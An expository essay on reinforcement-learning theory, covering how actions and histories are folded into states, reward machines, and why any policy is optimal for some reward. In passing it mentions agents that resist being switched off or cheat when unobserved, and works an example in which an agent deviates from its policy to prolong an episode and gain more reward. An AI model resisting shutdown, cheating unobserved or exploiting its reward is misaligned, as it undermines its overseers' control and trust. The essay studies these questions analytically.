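# Whether every behavior maximizes some reward once actions are folded into states

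## States, actions, rewards and the question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from numerical feedback. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each step the agent picks an action, then enters a new state and receives a number called the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Whoever sets up the problem decides what counts as doing well by choosing the reward.

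A reward can depend only on the agent's state, as when a cleaning robot gains a point whenever the floor is clean. It can also depend on the agent's actions, as when the robot loses a point each time it shoves a chair. Adding a record of the agent's past actions to the state turns the second kind of reward into the first. The penalty for shoving a chair becomes a low score for being in a state whose record contains a shove. Taken far enough, this method shows that any behavior maximizes some reward. AI safety researchers and moral philosophers have drawn quite different conclusions from this.

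### The model

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ. P(s'|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s', and γ sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

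*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook (2018), treats the Markov property as a requirement on the state rather than an assumption about the world. The state has to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. It can therefore include memories, and one of the chapter's examples is the state of not being sure where an object is. So the person who writes the model has a good deal of freedom over what counts as a state, and folding actions into states depends on that freedom.

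In a small example, an agent is always in one of two rooms, x or y. At each step it can stay or move, and moving always takes it to the other room. A coin toss decides which room it starts in. It earns a reward of 1 for each move and 0 for each stay.

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and there are four such policies for the two rooms: always move, always stay, go to x and remain there, or go to y and remain there. A stochastic policy assigns each action a probability. For example, the agent might toss a coin at every step to decide whether to move.

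A policy can also depend on the history, which is the full sequence of states and actions up to a given time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this a "trajectory". An agent that always moves from x produces the history x, move, y, move, x, and so on. In *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the most general policy has action probabilities that depend on the history as well as the current state. "Move twice, stay once, repeat" is such a policy. A rule that depends only on the current room can't reproduce it, because the agent sometimes leaves x and sometimes stays.

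To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole history. This is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones marked down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ is the reward for the second, and γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Sutton and Barto introduce discounting because an agent that earns 1 per step forever and an agent that earns 2 would otherwise both have infinite returns. With γ below 1, a steady reward of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so always moving in the two rooms has a return of 10 when γ = 0.9.

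When the environment or the policy is random, the quantity to maximize is the expected return, which is the average return over all possible histories, weighted by probability. The agent that tosses a coin at each step moves half the time on average, so its expected return is 5.

### What the reward can depend on

A state-only reward R(s) depends only on the agent's state. An action-dependent reward R(s,a) can differ between two actions taken in the same state. A reward R(s,a,s') can also depend on the state that follows the action.

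An example in Sutton and Barto seems to need the last form, because the same action in the same state can lead to two different rewards. A robot collects empty cans on battery power. If it searches when the battery is low, then with probability β the battery holds out and the robot collects r cans on average. Otherwise the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

But an agent that maximizes expected return cares only about the average reward, βr − 3(1 − β), which depends only on the state and action. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point for a broader class of problems that includes MDPs, where replacing R(s,a,s') with its average over next states gives an equivalent problem. R(s,a,s') is still useful when the transition probabilities aren't known in advance, but when they are known, it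 doesn't let a designer ask for anything that R(s,a) can't. Going from R(s) to R(s,a) does let a designer ask for more, as the two rooms will show.

All three forms are Markov rewards, meaning that they depend only on the current transition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) excludes rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length, which makes such rewards hard to learn from.

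A utility function on whole histories is more general still. It assigns a number to an entire course of events, and that number need not be a sum of rewards for single steps. For example, it could assign 1 to any history in which the agent moves exactly three times in its first ten steps, and 0 to every other history. The value of another move would then depend on how many moves the agent has already made, which can't be determined from the current room and action.

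*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces step-by-step rewards with utility functions on histories. Some of these functions have no optimal policy. In the paper's example, the agent ought to take a certain action eventually, but without discounting it always does better to wait one more step, and if it waits forever it never acts. To rule out such cases, the paper requires the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to utility.

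### Best, tied for best, and ranked

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. This can be a weak requirement, because every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Abel and colleagues designed an algorithm that takes a list of which policies should outperform which others and constructs a reward to match. Zero reward would satisfy any such list if ties were allowed, so they required each better policy's expected return to be higher by some minimum margin.

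Unique optimality is a more demanding notion, which requires a policy to be better than every policy that behaves differently in a situation that can arise. Abel and colleagues describe a two-state environment in which a designer wants one particular action in the second state, but an agent that acts as desired in the first state never reaches the second. Two policies that both act as desired in the first state and differ only in the second earn the same return under every reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) describes the designer's wish as a preference about impossible outcomes. It would be odd to fault reward functions for being unable to express such a preference.

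Which behaviors can be optimal depends partly on where the agent starts. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes a policy that is optimal for one distribution of starting states from a uniformly optimal policy, which is optimal for all such distributions. Uniform optimality is generally a much stronger condition, but the two are equivalent when every state has some chance of being the starting state. Here, a coin toss decides the starting room so that an optimal policy has to be optimal from both rooms.

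Choosing a best policy is different from ranking all policies. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. The instruction "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" determines the best behavior, but not whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing at the start forever. Most people who set such a task would have a view on that.

A reward function does settle it, because it gives every policy an expected return and so puts all of them in order. (If one compares policies state by state, as Sutton and Barto do, some pairs remain unranked. Averaging over the starting state removes the gaps.) In the two rooms, with γ = 0.9, the policy ordering looks like this:

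| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always move | 10 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 5 |
| Go to x and remain there | 0.5 |
| Go to y and remain there | 0.5 |
| Always stay | 0 |

If the reward is changed so that each stay in y carries a penalty of 5, always moving is still uniquely optimal. But the value of going to y and staying there, which used to tie with going to x, drops to −47. The two rewards have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently, so whether they count as "the same" reward depends on whether that means sharing a best policy or sharing the whole ranking.

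### The two rooms without action rewards

Suppose the designer still wants the agent to keep moving, but the reward can depend only on which room the agent is in. The agent receives a for each step that begins in x and b for each step that begins in y. Can the designer choose a and b so that always moving is the only optimal behavior?

Say x pays more. An agent that starts in x and stays there has a return of a/(1 − γ). One that starts in x and always moves collects a, then b, then a again, for a return of (a + γb)/(1 − γ²). Subtract the second from the first and the difference is

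γ(a − b)/(1 − γ²),

which is positive whenever a is greater than b and γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With a = 1, b = 0 and γ = 0.9, staying earns 10 and always moving about 5.3. An agent that starts in y should move once, to get to x, and then stop. If y pays more, the same argument runs with the rooms swapped.

The remaining possibility is that the rewards are equal. Every policy then receives the same reward at every step, so always moving is optimal, but so is never moving.

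The failure has a general cause. Oh's university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes through a proof from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), a paper on working out from an agent's behavior which rewards it could be maximizing. If the reward depends only on the state, the agent receives R(s) whatever it does in s. R(s) therefore cancels when the agent compares actions, and its choice depends only on the expected value of the next state.

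This applies to the rooms, where V(x) and V(y) are the best expected returns available from x and y. Moving is strictly better than staying in x only if V(y) is greater than V(x), and strictly better than staying in y only if V(x) is greater than V(y). These conditions cannot both hold. Rewarding the agent for the room it arrives in doesn't help, because one room would then have to be both the better and the worse place to arrive.

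An action-dependent reward avoids this problem because it can reward the move itself. In this example, a reward that equals 1 whenever two successive rooms differ also works. The state-only reward lacks only one step of memory. If the state also recorded the agent's last action, a reward that depended only on the state could reward moves.

### The question

It is open to dispute whether that last step solves the problem or replaces it with a different one. Bowling and colleagues say that the known limits on Markov reward hold "with respect to the same state space". Abel and colleagues consider letting rewards depend on history, ask whether the state space would then have to change too, and keep the states fixed. In the two rooms as originally described, a designer can use R(s,a) to ask for something she cannot ask for with R(s), but this advantage seems to vanish once she may redefine the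 states. Does action-dependent reward express anything that state reward cannot, or does the difference depend only on how someone chose to describe the environment?

Taking the same move further raises a second question. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that any history of behavior is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others. If every policy maximizes something, what does it tell us about a system to say that it maximizes a reward?

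The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that knowing a system maximizes some utility function tells us very little about whether it is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument as follows. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherent choice and goals.

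Knowing that the two-room agent maximizes some unspecified reward doesn't help us predict what it will do, because every policy maximizes a reward that is always zero. We could predict its behavior exactly if we knew that the reward was 1 per move.

People care about the first question because rewards that score conduct seem unlike rewards that score results, and Sutton and Barto tell designers to use reward for what they want achieved, "not how you want it achieved". They care about the second question because some arguments about AI risk begin from utility maximization. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes a line of thought that starts from coherence arguments, which hold that an agent that fails to maximize expected utility does worse by its own preferences. It concludes that advanced AI will consistently do whatever makes the outcomes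 it favors more likely.

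## How actions and histories are folded into states

The designer folds actions into states by recording the agent's last action in the state and rewarding that action one step later. In the two-room example, the state "in y, having just moved" then carries the reward of 1 for moving from x to y.

### One step of memory

Take an MDP with transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) and an action-dependent reward R(s,a). An enlarged state has three entries, which are the previous state, the action the agent took there, and the current state. At the start there is nothing to record, so each original state s also needs a blank version (–, –, s). An agent in (q, b, s) that takes action a arrives in (s, a, s') with probability

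P'((s, a, s') | (q, b, s), a) = P(s'|s,a).

The old entries q and b drop out and have no effect on where the agent goes. The new reward is

R'(s, a, s') = R(s,a), and R'(–, –, s) = 0.

R' is a state-only reward on the enlarged states. The action being rewarded is already part of the state, and the agent's next action does not affect the reward.

To see that the policy ordering survives, take any policy for the original MDP. It also works on the enlarged states, where it reads the current state and ignores the record. Each transition keeps its old probability, so every history is exactly as likely as before. A history that used to earn r₀, r₁, r₂, … now earns 0, r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and its return is

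G' = 0 + γr₀ + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂ + … = γG.

Every history's return is multiplied by γ, so every policy's expected return is too. This preserves the order of the policies unless γ = 0, when every return becomes 0. A designer can restore the original returns by dividing R' by γ, as *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) does.

Ma and Yu's enlarged state also includes the reward the agent received, because they want to preserve the whole distribution of returns, not just its average. In their example, a seller with no stock orders two units for a total of 8 and can sell each for 8. Demand is zero, one or two units with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the reward is −8, 0 or 8. Averaging the reward over the next states gives 0, which hides the one-in-four chance of losing 8 that the enlarged state preserves.

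A task with a fixed number of steps needs one extra step after folding, because the reward for the last action is given in the state that follows it. Without the extra step, an agent with a single decision to make in the two rooms would receive only the start state's reward of 0, whether it moved or stayed.

For the two rooms, eight combinations of previous room, action and current room are conceivable, but four of them can't happen (staying in x never leads to y). With the two start states, that leaves six:

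| Enlarged state | Reward | If the agent stays | If the agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in x | 0 | x after staying | y after moving |
| Start in y | 0 | y after staying | x after moving |
| x after staying | 0 | x after staying | y after moving |
| y after staying | 0 | y after staying | x after moving |
| x after moving | 1 | x after staying | y after moving |
| y after moving | 1 | y after staying | x after moving |

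With γ = 0.9, the return from always moving falls from 10 to 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The return from tossing a coin at each step falls from 5 to 4.5, and the return from always staying remains 0.

With only the original rooms as states, each room would have had to be worth more than the other. The enlarged states remove this conflict. An agent in x now compares "y after moving", worth 10, with "x after staying", worth 9, and an agent in y makes the same comparison with the rooms swapped.

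The designer can reduce the six states to four. "Start in x" and "x after staying" give the same reward and lead to the same next states, so they can be merged, as can the matching pair for y. Each of the four states records the room and whether the agent has just moved.

A reward can also be made to depend only on states without giving the agent any memory. Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, works through a textbook problem by placing a new state in the middle of each transition. Taking action a in s leads to an in-between state, which carries the reward and has only one action, leading to s'. Each old step now takes two, so the discount factor per step becomes √γ, and dividing the rewards by √γ makes up for the delay. In the two rooms, the in-between state for a move would have a reward of about 1.05. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) proves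 for a construction of this kind that the original states keep their relative frequencies, so an agent that used to spend twice as much time in x as in y still does.

### Whole histories

The record can cover more than one step. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) describes a standard method for problems in which an action takes effect m steps after the agent chooses it. The enlarged state lists the m pending actions. The reward depends on the action now taking effect, which is already on the list, so the newly chosen action does not affect the current reward. Each step of delay multiplies the number of states by the number of actions, so a ten-step delay in the two rooms would turn 2 states into 2,048.

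The longest possible record is the full history. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied decision processes with rewards that depend on history, called non-Markovian rewards. In one example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for coffee earlier. The usual methods for solving MDPs don't work directly here, because they assume the current state determines what the agent can still earn.

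Bacchus and colleagues give conditions under which an enlarged MDP can replace the original process. Each enlarged state is an original state plus a label, and each original state has one labeled version to start from. Whenever the original process can go from s to s' with some probability, every labeled version of s must lead to exactly one labeled version of s' with the same probability. The reward in an enlarged state must equal the reward that the original process gives for the history leading there. Under these conditions, a policy on the enlarged states has the same expected return as the matching history-dependent policy in the original process, so an optimal policy for the enlarged MDP gives an optimal policy for the original.

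A label that contains the entire history always meets these conditions, so any reward on histories can become a state-only reward. The histories here list only states, but a designer can include actions by first folding the last action into each state. The conversion works even for the utility function that assigns 1 to histories with exactly three moves in the first ten steps. The designer can give the whole reward on arrival in the state after the tenth step if that state's record contains exactly three moves, and scale the reward up to cancel the discount.

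The drawback is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the two rooms, the starting room and the agent's choices determine the whole history, so there are 2 · 2ⁿ histories of n steps. Suppose instead that the door is unreliable and either action can leave the agent in either room. Each step then has four possible outcomes, one for each pair of action and observed room, so there are 2 · 4ⁿ histories. That is about 2.1 million after ten steps and 2.2 trillion after twenty. The histories form a tree that branches four ways at every step, and its branches never rejoin.

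The number of policies grows even faster. An agent with three decisions to make can face 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 histories, and a deterministic policy assigns one of two actions to each. This gives 2⁴² policies, or over four trillion, compared with four when the policy could depend only on the current room.

### Remembering only what the reward needs

Most of this record is unnecessary. To tell whether the agent has made exactly three moves in ten steps, it's enough to know how many steps have passed and how many were moves, counting four or more moves as a single case. This takes 45 labels, compared with 2,047 sequences of up to ten actions. Bacchus and colleagues point to a more extreme case, in which the agent is rewarded in every state after it reaches some goal. One bit of memory is enough to record whether the agent has reached the goal, while a full record grows with every step.

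One algorithm for labeling states with the relevant history starts from a formula that describes when the reward is due. It works out what must have been true one step earlier, then one step before that, and so on. For example, suppose an environment has two true-or-false facts, P and Q, which give four original states. A reward is due when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. Where Q is false, no reward is due, and the label only has to record whether P held one step ago. Where Q is true, the label must record whether P held one step ago and whether it held two steps ago. That makes 2 · 2 + 2 · 4 = 12 enlarged states, compared with 64 for a full record of the current state and the two before it.

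The savings have limits. If the reward depends on whether P was true n steps ago, the agent has to remember P for each of the last n steps, which takes 2ⁿ labels. No labeling can use fewer, because each pattern of P over those steps leads to a different series of future rewards.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and changes state in response to each symbol it reads. *Reward machines*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, are finite automata that also output rewards. In *Reward Machines*, the fuller 2020 version by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, a machine has a finite set U of states, a starting state, a rule for changing state and a rule for assigning rewards. Its input comes from a labeling function, which identifies the events that have just occurred in the environment.

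In Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in the state "no coffee yet" and switches to "has coffee" when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it gets a reward of 1 and the task ends. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward for entering the office depends on history if the state is only the robot's location, but it is Markov if the state also includes the machine's state. The researchers show that a policy on these pairs of location and machine state has the same expected return under both descriptions.

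In the two-room example, a machine with three states can track a reward of 1 for every third move by counting moves and starting over after the third. Pairing each machine state with each room gives six pairs, however long the agent keeps going. The machine still gives the reward at the moment of the move, so a designer who wants a state-only reward also has to fold the last step into the state, as before.

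The designer often doesn't know the right reward machine in advance, so researchers have tried to learn it from experience. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) uses reward machines to map non-Markovian rewards to Markov ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) finds earlier learning methods fragile when rewards are noisy. A method that requires an exact fit might treat rewards of 0.98 and 1.03 as different and add a memory state to explain the difference. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) applies neural networks to the problem, while *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from a natural-language description of the task.

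### Rewards that need unlimited memory

Some rewards cannot be expressed by any enlarged MDP with finitely many states. Suppose the two-room agent receives 1 at each step after which it has moved exactly as often as it has stayed, and 0 at every other step. Suppose also that an enlarged MDP with N states could express this reward. There are N + 1 histories in which the agent starts in x and makes between 1 and N + 1 moves in a row. The MDP has only N states, so two of these histories, with i moves and j moves, must end in the same state. If the agent then stays i times, the reward for the last stay should be 1 after i moves and 0 after j moves. But the enlarged MDP goes through the same states during these stays in both cases, so it must give the same reward.

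Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines can separate only those histories that regular expressions can tell apart. Regular expressions can describe sequences, loops and conditions, but they can't keep an unlimited count, so a reward machine can't express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a state.

*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the machine. One counter is enough for the equal-numbers reward, since only the difference between moves and stays matters. The set of enlarged states is now infinite, but the number that can be reached grows slowly. In the first ten steps the difference can take only the 21 values from −10 to 10, while the number of possible histories doubles at every step.

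*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack as the extra memory, a list on which the machine adds and removes items only at the top. In one task, the agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by the same path. The machine adds each direction to the stack on the way in and checks them off in reverse on the way out. With four directions and a path of up to ten steps, the stack could hold any of about 1.4 million sequences. The machine needs the whole path to give the reward correctly, but the agent needs only the top item to choose its next move well, so a policy has to deal with just five cases (four directions and an empty stack).

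### What folding changes

Folding preserves the ordering of the agent's existing policies but also adds new policies. In the two-room example, the four merged states allow 16 deterministic policies, up from 4. Under one of the new policies, the agent moves if it has just stayed and stays if it has just moved, which no deterministic policy based on the room alone can achieve. If the reward is 1 per move, the new policies are harmless because none of them beats always moving. In the coffee task they are essential, because a robot in the corridor should head for the coffee machine or the office depending on what it is carrying. Busa's in-between states add no policies because the agent has no choice in them, but they work only for rewards that are already Markov.

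A policy that uses a record of the past needs access to that record after training too. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) examines agents whose enlarged state includes the rewards they have collected so far. An ordinary trained policy can run without anyone computing rewards, but these agents still need reward information when in use. The paper suggests that a learned model of the rewards could supply it.

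Learning also becomes harder. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state, is sure to find an optimal policy only if the agent tries every action in every state again and again. If all ten-step histories with the unreliable door were equally likely, the agent would see any particular one about once in two million attempts. A small machine greatly reduces this problem, and Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce it further by using each experience several times. If the robot wanders into the office without coffee, their method also updates its estimates for the case in which it had coffee, so the robot learns the way to the office before it has anything to deliver.

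On a fixed set of states, state-only rewards still differ from action-dependent ones. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that two environments can have the same optimal actions for every state-only reward but different optimal actions for some action-dependent reward, even with only two states and two actions. With two states and a state-only reward, the agent picks whichever action makes the better state more likely, however small the difference. If one action carries a penalty, the best choice also depends on how much more likely that action makes the better state.

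Folding gets around this by changing which situations count as the same state. In the original model, the agent returns to x repeatedly, and a state-only reward must be the same on every visit. If the state also records the previous step, x splits into two states that can have different rewards. If the state records the full history, the agent never returns to the same state, so the designer can set a separate reward for each moment of each possible history.

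## Why every policy is optimal for some reward

For any policy, a designer who can set a separate reward for each moment of each history can construct a reward that the policy maximizes. The simplest such reward is zero everywhere, which makes all policies optimal.

Ng and Russell ran into this when they tried to infer rewards from behavior, as a post on Skanda Vaidyanath's website recounts. They responded by looking for the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives, but that doesn't always help. With the state-only rewards they used, always moving between the two rooms is optimal only if both rooms give the same reward. Every reward that fits the behavior is then constant, so none separates always moving from any other policy.

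### Paying the agent to follow the policy

Rohin Shah's construction avoids ties. Take a deterministic policy π, and for every history h and action a let

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets a reward of 1 at each step where it takes the action π prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. If it always follows π, its discounted rewards add up to 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent that departs from π on some step can't make up the loss later, because no step gives a reward above 1. So π is uniquely optimal, provided the agent never stops acting. The history includes past actions, so π can be a rule like "move twice, stay once, repeat". Shah's argument about goal-directedness depends on this construction.

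*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) had a more practical purpose. In reward modeling, people give feedback on an agent's behavior, a model uses the feedback to learn what they want, and the agent trains on the rewards the model assigns. The researchers hoped this could remove a class of problems, including agents that resist being switched off or cheat when nobody is watching.

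They offered an "existence proof" that a suitable reward exists to be learned. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably. Suppose H isn't empty, and the agent is rewarded every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. They argued that any optimal policy then produces a history in H with probability 1.

A set of histories constrains the agent less than a policy does. If the user only wants the agent to settle in one room by the tenth step, H contains histories that end in x and histories that end in y, and many policies are optimal.

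The proof requires at least one policy that keeps the history in H however chance turns out, which is slightly stronger than requiring H to be nonempty. Suppose the door is unreliable again, and H contains only histories in which the agent changes rooms at every step. Such histories are possible, but no policy can guarantee one.

The proof shows that a suitable reward exists, but Leike and colleagues then list further requirements that it does not establish. The reward model needs enough capacity to represent the reward, and it has to learn the reward from a reasonable amount of feedback and generalize correctly to new situations. The trained agent then has to come close enough to optimal behavior.

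### When following the policy ends the episode

David Krueger, one of Leike's coauthors, pointed out that under Shah's utility function, an agent that departs from π can get reward again as soon as it does what π would do next. In the version Krueger had in mind, an agent that leaves H gets no reward from then on. He warned that Shah's version might lead an agent to depart from π to prolong the episode and collect more reward later.

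For example, suppose an agent starts in state s0, where it can stop, which ends the episode, or continue to s1. In s1 it can stop or loop back to s1. The policy π stops in s0 and loops forever in s1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and each step that follows π gives a reward of 1.

If the agent stops at once, as π requires, its return is 1. If it continues to s1 and then loops, it gets nothing for the first step and 1 for every later one:

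0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

The agent does best by disobeying once so that it can obey forever after.

Shah agreed, and explained that he had been assuming an agent that never stops. If the end of the episode is itself a state in which the agent goes on collecting 1 per step, then stopping is worth 10 and continuing is still worth 9. Two other repairs work even when episodes really do end:

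| Reward | Stop in s0 | Continue, then loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each compliant step | 1 | 9 |
| 0 for compliance, −1 for each deviation | 0 | −1 |
| 1 for each compliant step until the first deviation, then nothing | 1 | 0 |

The penalty in the second row is the original reward minus 1 at every step. If the agent acted forever, the subtraction would lower every return by 10 and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. When episodes can end, it removes the advantage of longer ones. Even without discounting, no policy can earn more than 0, and any policy that might deviate has an expected return below 0.

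The repair in the third row is Krueger's. It needs one bit of memory to record whether the agent has ever deviated, so the reward isn't Markov on the original two states. It also gives the agent no reason to return to π after deviating, because every reward from then on is 0. The penalty, by contrast, reduces the reward for each further deviation.

Rewarding an agent for following a policy can fail to make that policy optimal, even if the agent never stops. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) remark in passing that if each state has a unique optimal action, a reward that fits could give any positive amount for that action and 0 for the others. This can fail if the amounts differ between states. Suppose π always stays, the reward for staying is 1 in x and 100 in y, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent in x gets a total of 10 if it stays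 there forever, but 900 if it moves to y and stays there. Penalties for deviating can differ between states without causing this problem, because an agent that never deviates never incurs one.

### When the original states are enough

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that any policy based only on the current state is optimal for some reward. The proof uses a reward of 0 for every action that the policy takes with positive probability in a state, and −1 for every other action. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy for this reward.

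This reward has the form R(s,a), so it doesn't require folding actions into states. In the original two rooms, a designer can use it to make any of the four deterministic policies uniquely optimal. For "go to x and remain there", she penalizes moving from x and staying in y. With a state-only reward, she can make only two of the four uniquely optimal, by assigning a higher reward to x or to y. She can't do this for always moving or always staying.

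Folding is necessary if the reward must depend on the state alone, or if the policy depends on the past. For the policy "move twice, stay once, repeat", the state must include the agent's position in the cycle, which gives six combinations of room and position.

The reward in this construction contains a full copy of the policy, so a designer who could write down the reward could write down the policy instead, at about the same length. The agent also doesn't need to plan ahead. Every state has value 0 if the agent follows π from there, so it only has to avoid the penalty on the current step.

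Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem "rather trivial" if a task is just a deterministic policy based on the current state. They prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies. In robotics, for example, training usually won't find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

### Policies that use chance

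The penalty is much less useful for singling out a policy that acts at random. An agent that tosses a coin at each step takes both actions with positive probability in both rooms, so neither action carries a penalty. The reward is therefore zero everywhere, and the agent's policy ties with every other policy.

A result by Skalse and Abate implies that no other Markov reward does better. Each way of assigning a nonempty set o(s) of permitted actions to every state s defines a set of policies, containing all those that take only permitted actions. Skalse and Abate prove that the sets defined this way are exactly the sets of optimal policies that Markov rewards can have.

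Half of the proof is the penalty again, with a reward of 0 for actions in o(s) and −1 for the rest. For the other half, let Q*(s,a) be the best expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q* in each state, and it makes no difference how the policy divides its choices among actions that tie. So o(s) is the set of actions with the highest Q*. (This assumes that every state can arise, as the random starting room ensures here.)

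In each room, the optimal actions can be staying, moving or both, which makes nine possible sets of optimal policies. Four of these sets contain only one policy, which is deterministic. The coin-tosser belongs only to the set in which both actions are optimal in both rooms, and that set contains every policy. Any Markov reward that makes the coin-tosser optimal therefore makes every policy optimal.

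Skalse and Abate give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move with equal probability the unique optimal policy. A human player randomizes so that her opponent can't predict her. In an MDP, what happens next depends on the action the agent takes, not on how likely the agent was to take it, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable.

Another example is the task "always go in the same direction", where any direction will do. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is any mixture of the two. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the optimal policies as a convex set, which contains every mixture of its members.

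Folding solves the direction problem because the state can record the agent's first direction, which lets the designer penalize every later step that goes a different way. It doesn't solve rock-paper-scissors, because an MDP with enlarged states is still an MDP and the same result applies. A utility function on whole histories doesn't solve it either. The expected utility of a random policy is a weighted average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies, so at least one deterministic policy does at least as well.

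Showing that a policy is optimal for some reward is different from explaining a single run of behavior. Suppose the coin-tosser happens to move, move and then stay. Under a utility function that assigns 1 to histories beginning with those three choices and 0 to all others, the agent did the best it could have done on that run. But its policy is far from optimal, because it makes those choices only one time in eight, and an agent that makes them every time does better.

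### Adding a bonus for randomness

Some learning methods add a bonus for unpredictable behavior, partly to encourage exploration. An agent that follows a policy q then receives

R(s,a) − λ log q(a|s)

at each step, where λ sets the size of the bonus. The average of −log q(a|s) over the agent's choices is the entropy of those choices. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action in s, and highest if all actions are equally likely.

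With this bonus, a random policy can be uniquely optimal. Cao and colleagues prove that if π gives every action a positive probability in every state, the reward R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) makes π optimal. To see why, set λ = 1. An agent that follows q receives, on average, the following amount in state s:

Σₐ q(a|s) [log π(a|s) − log q(a|s)].

This is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The negative divergence is 0 if q and π agree in s and below 0 if they don't. So π has a total of 0, and any policy that behaves differently in a state it can reach has a lower total.

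Suppose the designer wants the two-room agent to move three times out of four. Moving then pays log 0.75, or about −0.29, and staying pays log 0.25, or about −1.39. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

| Policy | From the reward | From the bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move with probability 3/4 | −5.62 | 5.62 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at each step | −8.37 | 6.93 | −1.44 |
| Always move | −2.88 | 0 | −2.88 |
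| Always stay | −13.86 | 0 | −13.86 |

Under the reward alone, always moving would be best. Adding the bonus makes the mixture best instead. The bonus can do this because it depends on the agent's probabilities, and no ordinary reward does. If the target is the coin-tosser, the reward is about −0.69 for both actions, so the preference for randomness comes entirely from the bonus.

The method can't handle a deterministic policy, because the logarithm of 0 isn't finite. When it does work, log π is one of many rewards for which π is optimal. Cao and colleagues show that, for any function v on states, adding v(s) minus γ times the expected v of the next state to log π gives a reward with π as its optimum, and that every such reward has this form. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding result for tasks with a fixed number of steps,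 where both the policy and the reward can change from one step to the next.

### Utilities with no best policy

Every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some utility function on histories, but some utility functions have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter give an example of endless waiting in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In a two-room version, the agent earns a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first moves at step t, nothing else earns reward, and there is no discounting. Moving later always earns more (0.5 at step 2, 0.99 at step 100), but never moving earns 0.

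Wyeth and Hutter require utility functions to be continuous, which rules this function out. Continuity means that, for any infinite history, the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps get closer to its own utility as n grows, with the gap shrinking to zero. This function fails at the history in which the agent never moves. That history has utility 0, but for every n, some histories that match it for n steps have utilities close to 1.

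Continuity guarantees an optimal policy because the agent has only finitely many actions and observations at each step. Any sequence of better and better policies therefore contains policies that agree with some limiting policy for longer and longer. In the example, the limit of moving later and later is never moving, and the utility drops from nearly 1 to 0. A continuous utility function rules out such a drop, so the limiting policy achieves the utility that the sequence approaches.

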